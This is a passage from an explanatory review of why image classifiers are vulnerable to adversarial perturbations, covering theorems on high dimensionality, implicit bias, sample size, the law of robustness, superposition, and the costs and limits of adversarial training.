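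The limit is much looser for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covered 1% of handwritten digits but was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A convolutional network they trained misclassified 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Existing networks could therefore become much more robust without first becoming more accurate. The spheres vary equally in every direction, but handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors far out in a direction with a lot of variation can be a long way from most digits.

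### A theorem about all possible images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a limit for images whose pixel values can be anything from 0 to 1. These images fill a cube with one dimension per pixel value. The theorem applies to any classifier and to any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. At least the following share of the class's images is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε:

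1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is the highest density the class's images reach anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1.

Suppose two classes divide the cube equally, and each class's images are spread evenly over its half. Then U is 2, and with ε = 1 the formula gives 99.94% for any number of pixels. The typical distance between two random images, however, grows with the number of pixels, and is about 23 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

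Photographs are far from evenly spread. If every pixel value in some class stays within half of its possible range, U is at least 2^3,072, or about 10^925. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, far above the usual budget of 0.5. Photographs are even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorem is also weak when the limit applies to the change in each pixel. With a budget of 8/255, even a tighter version of the formula guarantees only about 6% for the two evenly spread classes.

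Other theorems have similar assumptions. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result for spheres to other distributions, including bell-shaped clouds of points wider in some directions than others. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that such arguments work only if natural images lie near the edge of the region for their class. Most of a high-dimensional region's volume is near its edge, but photographs might all lie near the middle.

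Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data affects robustness more than its dimension does. They present an example class of images in which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link. Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits supports this view, because a linear classifier was no easier to fool when the images had 51 times as many pixels.

### Networks with random weights

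Other theorems concern untrained networks with random weights. For a typical network of this kind, some perturbation with a length of roughly the image's length divided by √d will change the answer, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the perturbation would have a length of about 0.5. The theorems give only how this length scales with d, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

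Researchers first proved this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, including those with ReLU units. That proof shows that the perturbations exist but not how to find them.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step is enough to change a random convolutional network's answer. The sign of the network's score determines the answer, and the score has roughly the same size however many inputs there are. The gradient of the score does not shrink as the number of inputs grows, and it hardly changes over a short distance. A step of fixed length in the right direction therefore changes the sign with a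 probability of at least 95%. The image's length as a vector grows with the number of inputs, so the step becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it.

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a limit on how wide each layer is compared with the one before, and smooth units, so it doesn't cover ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

A random network has not learned to recognise anything, so it has no correct answer for the perturbation to change. These theorems are still relevant because training starts from random weights. They show that networks start out fragile, so training has to remove that fragility to make them robust.

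### A robust classifier with the same number of inputs

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares neural networks with the best possible classifier for the same task. It finds that in d dimensions, the smallest perturbation that fools a network can be as little as 1/√d of the length needed to fool the best classifier. A press release from the University of Iowa (February 2026) presented the work as mathematical evidence that deep networks have a fundamental limitation with high-dimensional data.

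A two-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose class A consists of the points (13, 1) and (−7, 1), and class B consists of (7, −1) and (−13, −1). The best straight boundary uses only the second number, and every point is 1 unit from it. But the nearest points of opposite classes are 6.32 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest known point tolerates any perturbation shorter than 3.16. A straight boundary cannot use the difference between the classes in the first number, because that number also varies within each class.

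Gao and colleagues call this loss feature compression and proved that it can get worse as the number of dimensions grows. In one of their tasks, each input is a sum of d random patterns, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last pattern determines the class. A linear network has to ignore any part of the last pattern that a combination of the others could reproduce. The remaining part has a length of about 1, compared with about √d for the full pattern.

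They trained 50 linear networks on a version of this task with 12 dimensions, and 20 reached perfect accuracy. Of those 20, 18 had learned the direction that the theory predicted. The perturbation needed to fool these 18 was, on average, 0.36 times the size of the one needed to fool the best classifier, close to the predicted 0.33. Networks with ReLU units had a similar ratio.

There is less evidence for real images. The researchers tested five handwritten digits and four photographs of English springers, a breed of dog. For each springer, they took half the distance to the most similar Afghan hound photograph they had selected. The perturbations that made an ImageNet network call a springer an Afghan hound were 6% to 8% of that length. The half-distance is only a rough estimate of the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, because a collection of photographs contains very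 few of the possible pictures of Afghan hounds.

The theorems mostly cover linear networks with particular outputs, and Gao and colleagues say their analysis needs extending to more general data, networks and training methods. Their result counts against the idea that any classifier would be fragile, because the best classifier has as many inputs as the network, yet its tolerance grows with the number of dimensions. In these tasks, the network is fragile because it uses only part of the difference between the classes.

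### How much of image space counts as a cat?

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the important dimension is that of the set of images a network accepts, rather than the number of pixels. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" therefore includes any static that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

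Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them with a search much like PGD, but without a perturbation budget. Each search starts from an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and takes small gradient steps that raise the probability of "cat" until it exceeds 0.9.

They measured the dimension of the resulting images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions:

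(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio would be 10. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, these two distances tend to be nearly equal. This method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

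The table gives the participation ratios for networks without special training for robustness. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Its manifold for a prompt consists of images that match the text much more closely than photographs usually do.

| Network | Number of inputs | Network's manifold | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
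| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, pictures of rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. Samples from these networks' manifolds look like static to a person. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP a prompt of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its manifold had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension depends little on the prompt's meaning.

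They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so a picture of anything else is bound to be close to it. If they are right, more robust networks should have manifolds with fewer dimensions. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. They found the same trend on ImageNet. The manifolds with the fewest dimensions were also the furthest from random static.

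Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, still far above the figure for natural images. But the ratio varied between classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes' manifolds looked like the right animal.

The correlation does not show that a high dimension causes fragility. The sampling method makes the two hard to separate, because each search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change makes the network classify static as a cat, the final image is still almost pure static, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. A ratio near 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how easily the network is fooled. That would also explain why the meaningless prompt gave nearly the same result as the real ones.

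Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in ways other than the size of these sets. Adversarial training, the dominant way to make a network robust, could change both the dimension of these sets and robust accuracy without one causing the other. None of the 18 networks was trained directly to lower the dimension. A stronger test would lower it without adversarial training and then measure whether robust accuracy rises.

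Salvatore and colleagues support their causal argument with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid placed at random in image space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. In this model, raising the manifold's dimension brings it closer to the image, but not close enough to explain perturbations that people cannot see.

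### Can the same perturbations mislead people?

People also classify detailed images, so they are another test of whether fragility is inevitable. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered photographs to 38 volunteers. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so the researchers made perturbations that fooled ten image classifiers at once and relied on them transferring to people. To each classifier they added a first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does.

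Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns. The volunteers then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The short exposure made the task hard enough for small effects to show up and limited the time the volunteers had to reconsider their first impression.

The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. People could notice them but, given enough time, could still recognise the original animal. Such changes might reduce accuracy just by making the picture less clear, so as a control the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation had nearly the same visual statistics, but its pattern no longer lined up with the picture.

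In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, volunteers might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". A perturbation that only made the picture less clear would not favour either answer.

Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations made for neural networks also influenced people's choices, and Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that such perturbations shifted people's choices slightly. Human vision therefore seems to respond to some of the same patterns as neural networks, which fits the evidence that some perturbations contain real information about the class they imitate.

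The effect on people is much weaker, though. A perturbation of 8/255 can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, while Elsayed and colleagues needed larger perturbations and very short exposures to measure an effect on people. This comparison may overstate human robustness, because the search used the gradients of artificial networks. A search using the gradients of a person's own visual system might find much smaller effective perturbations. The experiments therefore do not prove that human vision is robust to every small change, but they provide no evidence that it is as fragile as an ordinary network.

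Robustness also varies widely among networks with the same number of inputs. The 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all take 3,072 inputs, but their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to over 70%. High dimension explains why a chosen perturbation can be dozens of times shorter than random noise that causes the same mistake, and how errors too rare for any test set to reveal can lie close to most inputs. But a photograph's distance from the decision boundary also depends on how the images are distributed and on which of the many accurate classifiers training produces.

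## Why does training settle on a fragile network when a sturdier one exists?

Nakkiran built his toy dataset of squares so that robustness would be easy. The images are the size of CIFAR-10's. Each pixel value is −1 in a black image and +1 in a white one, plus or minus random noise of up to 0.1. One training label in ten is wrong. A classifier that checks the sign of the sum of the pixel values can still tell black from white when every value changes by almost 0.9, because every value starts at least 0.9 away from zero.

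Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility also depended on both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

Nakkiran's explanation is that the network learns the correct boundary first and then has to become very steep to fit the wrong labels, since a white image labelled "black" differs from the other white images only in its noise. But a network could be steep near the mislabelled images without being fragile elsewhere. For example, a rule could classify images by colour except within 0.05 per pixel value of a mislabelled training image, where it would give that image's wrong label. This rule would fit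 every training label. A new image will almost certainly differ from each mislabelled one by at least 0.18 in some pixel value, so no change smaller than 0.13 per value can reverse the rule's answer. A classifier can therefore fit the wrong labels and still be 13 times as robust as the one Nakkiran got.

### Blending features together

When many networks fit the training data, the training procedure influences which one gradient descent reaches. Researchers call this the implicit bias of gradient descent. The simplicity bias described earlier is one example.

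Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can still lower the cost by making the weights larger and the answers more confident. Earlier theorems show that the direction in which the weights grow approaches a candidate solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

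Small weights do not guarantee a distant decision boundary, as a simple case from the paper shows. With 10,000 inputs, place one training example on each axis of input space, 100 units from the origin, and assign half of the examples to each class. Two networks classify these examples perfectly, and both have one hidden unit per example:

- In one network, a negative bias keeps each unit off until the input is halfway to that unit's example. Only one unit responds to each example, and no change shorter than 50 can reverse the answer.
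- The other network has weights half as large and no biases. It gives the same scores on all the training examples, but each example leaves the other 9,999 units on the verge of switching on. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 inputs that belong to the opposite class switches on 5,000 units slightly, and together they reverse the answer. This change has a length of only 2.83.

Training implicitly tends toward small weights, and the fragile network has smaller weights than the sturdier one. Vardi and colleagues proved that if the training examples are nearly perpendicular and there are few enough of them, every network that training can converge to is fragile. A single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools the network on all the training examples. The proof doesn't cover new examples, and it requires fewer training examples than the network has inputs. But in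 experiments with random data, the same kind of perturbation worked on at least 92% of the training examples even when there were far more examples than inputs. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and much larger training sets, provided that the data form clusters. The class "dog", for instance, might have one cluster per breed. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres are perpendicular to one another and all a distance L from the origin.

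One way to classify these data is to add up the 50 centres of the positive class, subtract the 50 centres of the negative class and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. An example at a positive centre has a score of L × L. The weights have a length of √100 × L, or 10L, so the distance from the example to the boundary is

L² / 10L = L/10

The shortest move to the boundary shifts the example by L/100 towards each of the 50 negative centres and by L/100 away from each of the 50 positive ones. Together, these 100 small shifts reduce its score to zero, even though it still has a component of 0.99L along its own centre and no more than 0.01L along any other.

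A nearest-centre rule, which gives each example the class of the closest centre, is far harder to fool. Any two centres are √2 × L apart, so an example has to move half that distance, or 0.71L, before another centre is equally close. With 10,000 clusters, this distance would still be 0.71L, but the linear classifier's would shrink to L/100.

Both rules classify ordinary examples near the cluster centres correctly. Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks with one hidden layer resemble the linear classifier. These networks are accurate on new examples, but a perturbation whose size is proportional to 1/√(number of clusters) fools them. A network with one unit per cluster would be about as robust as the data allow. The theorem holds for any width, so training does not produce the robust network even when there are more than enough units for it.

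Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that in this situation each hidden unit's weights end up pointing in the average direction of one class's centres, instead of towards a single centre. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with a finite number of steps, under strict assumptions. The centres must be exactly perpendicular, the starting weights must be tiny, and the number of inputs must grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. But they saw the same pattern in a less artificial test, where they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a network. Each unit's weights aligned about equally with all five classes in its group.

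Averaging features can also make a network harder to fool. It did in the earlier example of 50 features, because every image contained all 50 and each added to the score that an adversary had to overcome. But an example from one of the 100 clusters contains only one of the 100 features. The other 99 add nothing to its score, and an adversary can still use them.

If this is what makes networks fragile, training them to keep the features separate should help. Min and Vidal changed the hidden units so that each raises its output to a power, such as 3. Suppose the network in the example above has one unit per centre, and lengths are measured in units of L. After the move of L/10, the correct unit's output is 0.99 and the 50 opposing units' outputs add up to 0.50. If each output is cubed, the correct unit's output becomes 0.97 and the opposing units' total falls to 0.00005, so the opposing units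 have almost no effect. The power also makes each unit respond much more strongly to the cluster it already points towards, which should encourage the units to specialise during training. Min and Vidal proved only part of this, but shallow networks with the new units were also much more robust on real datasets.

More detailed labels are another remedy. Li and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to identify the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns each cluster's centre separately, and the resulting classifier is as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. The labels alone do not ensure this, because a fragile network can also identify every cluster correctly with a cost close to zero. The robustness also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which leads to a fragile network when the labels give only the class.

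On CIFAR-10, networks trained with all ten labels were more robust at separating the two groups of five classes than networks trained with only two labels. But CIFAR-10 normally has ten labels, and the standard ten-class network of Ilyas and colleagues had 0.0% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.5 in L2 norm, the usual limit. Blending between labelled classes can therefore explain only part of the fragility, although a network may also blend different kinds of image within a class.

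### Too few examples to learn the robust rule

In the cluster task, the training data are enough to find a robust classifier, since a nearest-neighbour rule needs only one example from each tight cluster. In other tasks, a training set can be large enough for high accuracy but too small for finding the robust rule.

Consider a task with 10,000 inputs. In the first class, each input has a mean of +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that the learner does not know. In the second class, all the signs are reversed. Every input also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The ideal linear classifier multiplies each input by the sign of its mean in the first class and adds up the results. A learner can approximate this simply by reversing the signs of the training examples from the second class, averaging them with those from the first, and using the averages as weights. The table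 shows how well this works when an adversary can shift each input by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered examples | Accuracy on shifted examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |
| Ideal weights | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a single training example, the weights consist mostly of that example's noise. This hardly affects ordinary accuracy, because the noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise in the weights and the effects nearly cancel out. An adversary, however, can choose shifts whose effects all add up. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1.6.

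Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, for data of this kind, robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy by a factor that grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs. They also trained networks adversarially on subsets of real image datasets, choosing the best settings for each training set size. Reaching a given level of robust accuracy took significantly more examples than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy.

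In this task, unlike the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the ideal classifier is both accurate and robust, so collecting more data eventually removes the problem. But the proof concerns simple bell-shaped classes and does not establish how many photographs a deep network would need.

### Too few parameters to fit noise smoothly

A network can also be too small to be robust. A function's smoothness can be measured by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output changes as its input moves. If a network's score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore guarantees that small perturbations won't change a confident answer.

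Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant for any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would allow. If n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of parameters, then, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n × d / p)

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. By this estimate, a model that fits them with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit change in input) of at least about 28, and lowering that to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

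The proof uses the concentration of measure described in the previous section. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value at nearly every point, so it is unlikely to match random labels. A function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

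The theorem covers deep networks. Its main conditions are that the labels are noisy, the parameters are not extremely large, and the inputs are concentrated roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the last condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, and their bound for arbitrary bounded data is √(n/p), without the factor d.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the original bound under a weaker concentration assumption, but only when the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p, and Peter shows that this lower figure is correct for some data. A smooth fit would then need at least about n√d parameters, or 1.7 million for MNIST instead of 47 million. Peter also reports that in July 2026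 Shmalo proved the bound, up to one logarithmic factor, for the case originally conjectured: two-layer networks with weights of any size and normally distributed inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments on adversarially trained networks, but stressed that the comparison was speculative. They replaced d with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150 for handwritten digits, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. This gives a minimum of 1 million to 10 million parameters, while the networks in the experiments became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust ImageNet networks of the time had.

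The bound does not explain the fragile network in Nakkiran's experiment. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, and n × d for the squares is 31 million, so the formula allows the network to be quite smooth. The Lipschitz constant also measures only the steepest place in the input space. The rule that makes exceptions near mislabelled images is very steep around each of them, but a new image is far from all of them. Having enough parameters also does not ensure robustness. Peter cites work in which random-feature models, where only the last layer is trained, remained fragile at every size.

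Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could avoid the problem by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. This is consistent with Nakkiran's result, since his network was robust after one pass through the data.

### Packing many features into few units

A network layer can represent a feature as a direction, so that the more of the feature an input contains, the further the layer's outputs move that way. A layer of 20 units can have only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from any given input, the layer can represent many more features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, because each feature that is present slightly changes the readings of the others.

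In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples exploit this interference. Suppose a layer of 20 units holds 100 features. The overlap between two feature directions must then typically be at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If one feature is present at full strength, the readings of the others change by about 0.2, and the network can learn a bias that cancels errors of this size. But to change the reading of one target feature, an attacker can change the other 99 by 0.05 each, choosing the direction of each change so that all their effects on the target have the same sign. The target's reading then changes by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.0, as much as if the feature itself had appeared, even though the perturbation has a length of only 0.5.

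Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 inputs, each standing for one feature, into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition across 30 models by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% of the time down to 10%, because rarer features are easier to pack together. Models with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt with perturbations 10% as long as the input, although vulnerability dipped when features shared directions in opposite pairs.

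They then intervened in the other direction by training the models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples. The models became more robust and packed in fewer features. The ordinary models had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones. Some robust models were sturdier than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

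The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so they could only compare ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The reconstructions were more accurate for the adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD perturbations also increased the average number of active features in the last stage of the ordinary network from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but adversarially trained networks may be easier to reconstruct for some other reason, and an attack could activate extra features without depending on interference.

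Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated relationship between superposition and fragility. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many units a layer would need to hold its features without interference. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should always lower this number. It lowered the number for narrow networks and harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but could double it with two. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. Networks with spare capacity may therefore become robust by adding features.

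Superposition can be enough to cause fragility, at least in a simple setting. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the hidden layer had one unit per class, all 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed. When it had fewer units than classes, PGD succeeded, and its perturbations closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features. Perturbations also transferred between networks that arranged their features in the same way. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% when the inputs were independent and each network arranged its features differently.

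Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the final one had only two units to represent ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the perturbations well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. Interference between classes in that layer therefore explains little about an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, although earlier layers may contain other features in superposition. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary, and that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

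### Do the explanations compete?

Only the law of robustness has been proved for deep networks, and it gives the minimum size a network needs to fit its data smoothly without showing that training will find such a fit. The proofs about blended features apply to networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular data. The result on sample size concerns idealised data, and the direct evidence that superposition causes fragility comes from small models.

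The explanations are mostly compatible because each concerns a different obstacle to robustness. A training set may be too small to reveal the robust rule, or a network too small to represent it. Even with enough data and a large enough network, gradient descent may lead to a different solution. Feature averaging and superposition have similar effects. The linear classifier in the cluster example compresses 100 features into one score, and an adversary defeats it by adding up small changes to all of them, as in a layer with superposition.

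These explanations make different predictions about wider networks. If features share units because there are too few units, widening the network should reduce the interference. According to the theorems on clustered data, a wider network blends the features anyway, and in Vardi and colleagues' experiments, which used standard training, making the hidden layer 80 times as wide did not help. In the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss, which used adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% once the networks had around 200,000 parameters. Extra capacity may therefore improve robustness only when the training objective rewards robustness.

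## Does changing the training objective remove the fragility?

Adversarial training puts robustness into the cost itself, by adding the maximum that the standard cost lacks:

minimise over w: average over the examples of [largest loss at x + δ, for any δ within the budget]

The program runs two nested loops. For each batch of images, the inner loop holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer loop then holds the perturbed images fixed and takes one gradient descent step on the weights to lower the loss on those images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten search steps of 2/255 each.

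For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated directly. The cat classifier described earlier has 3,072 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and changing each input by at most ε = 8/255 can lower its score from 1.0 to −0.93. The loss on that photograph is 0.31 in standard training and 1.26 in adversarial training. In general, the worst perturbation subtracts ε times the size of each weight from the score for the right class, so a weight helps only if its input contributes more than that.

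Suppose one pixel averages 0.51 in photographs of cats and 0.49 in other photographs. A weight of 0.02 on this pixel moves the average score by 0.0002 in the right direction, but lets an adversary move it by 0.00063 in the wrong direction. If the pixels vary independently, the best weight for this pixel against the adversary is zero. Adversarial training therefore discards weak clues that would have raised accuracy on unaltered images, as any robust classifier must in the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

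### What the network learns instead

Deep networks change in a similar way. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more reliant on broad patterns of light and dark. It also makes a network's internal representations of an image and its perturbed copy more similar, but makes the representations of different images less varied.

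Huang and colleagues then kept only the directions in which one robust CIFAR-10 network's representations varied most. With 14 directions, the network retained 99% of its ordinary accuracy. Its robust accuracy was highest with nine directions and fell as they restored more. This suggests that perturbations work mainly through directions that matter little for ordinary photographs, which fits Tanay and Griffin's idea of a boundary that tilts along directions of low variation.

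Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks also accept a narrower range of images as members of a class. But that range need not match what people would accept. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four highly robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make pictures on which two of them disagreed. One network might confidently label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". The pictures did not have to be close to any photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

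The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because exactly one network in each pair could match a given choice, so the result shows only that no network did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. Those networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust networks agreed with people more often. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs, and these pictures could be far from all of them.

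### What robustness costs

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step search multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three search steps instead of ten in its ImageNet experiments to save computation.

Longer training can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through the data, then fell as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The most effective remedy so far is to add training images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. In results that Huang and colleagues compare, a network trained without generated images reached a robust accuracy of 55.27%. A similar network reached 63.35% with 1 million generated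 images, and the same design reached 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. This agrees with the earlier finding that robustness can take far more examples than ordinary accuracy.

Papers on robust networks usually report their accuracy on unaltered images, but not how much better a standard network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench ranking with standard ones. The table below shows the most robust network on each benchmark. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points, among all robust networks for which Bunzel had a figure for a standard network of exactly the same design.

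| Benchmark and budget | Leader: unaltered images | Leader: robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 |

The true drop in accuracy may be larger, because some of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra data and the standard ImageNet networks were trained with an older recipe that newer ones improve on. But in two cases a robust network scored about 0.4 points higher than its standard counterpart, so robust training does not always cause a large drop.

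### Where robust accuracy stands

A standard CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy close to zero at 8/255. RobustBench lists a 2019 network at 59.53%, and the record has risen from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28% now. Adversarial training has therefore removed most of the fragility this test measures, but about a fifth of the photographs the best network classifies correctly still have an adversarial example within the budget. The same is true of the top-ranked ImageNet network.

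Progress on the ranking has stalled, and Bunzel notes that its newest entry dates from 2024. But in February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet, with smaller networks than the top entries use. They added a term to the training objective that makes the classifier's internal representation of a perturbed image resemble a diffusion model's representation of the same picture.

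### How far scale can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. The fit suggests that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, the network and the dataset should each be about ten times as large.

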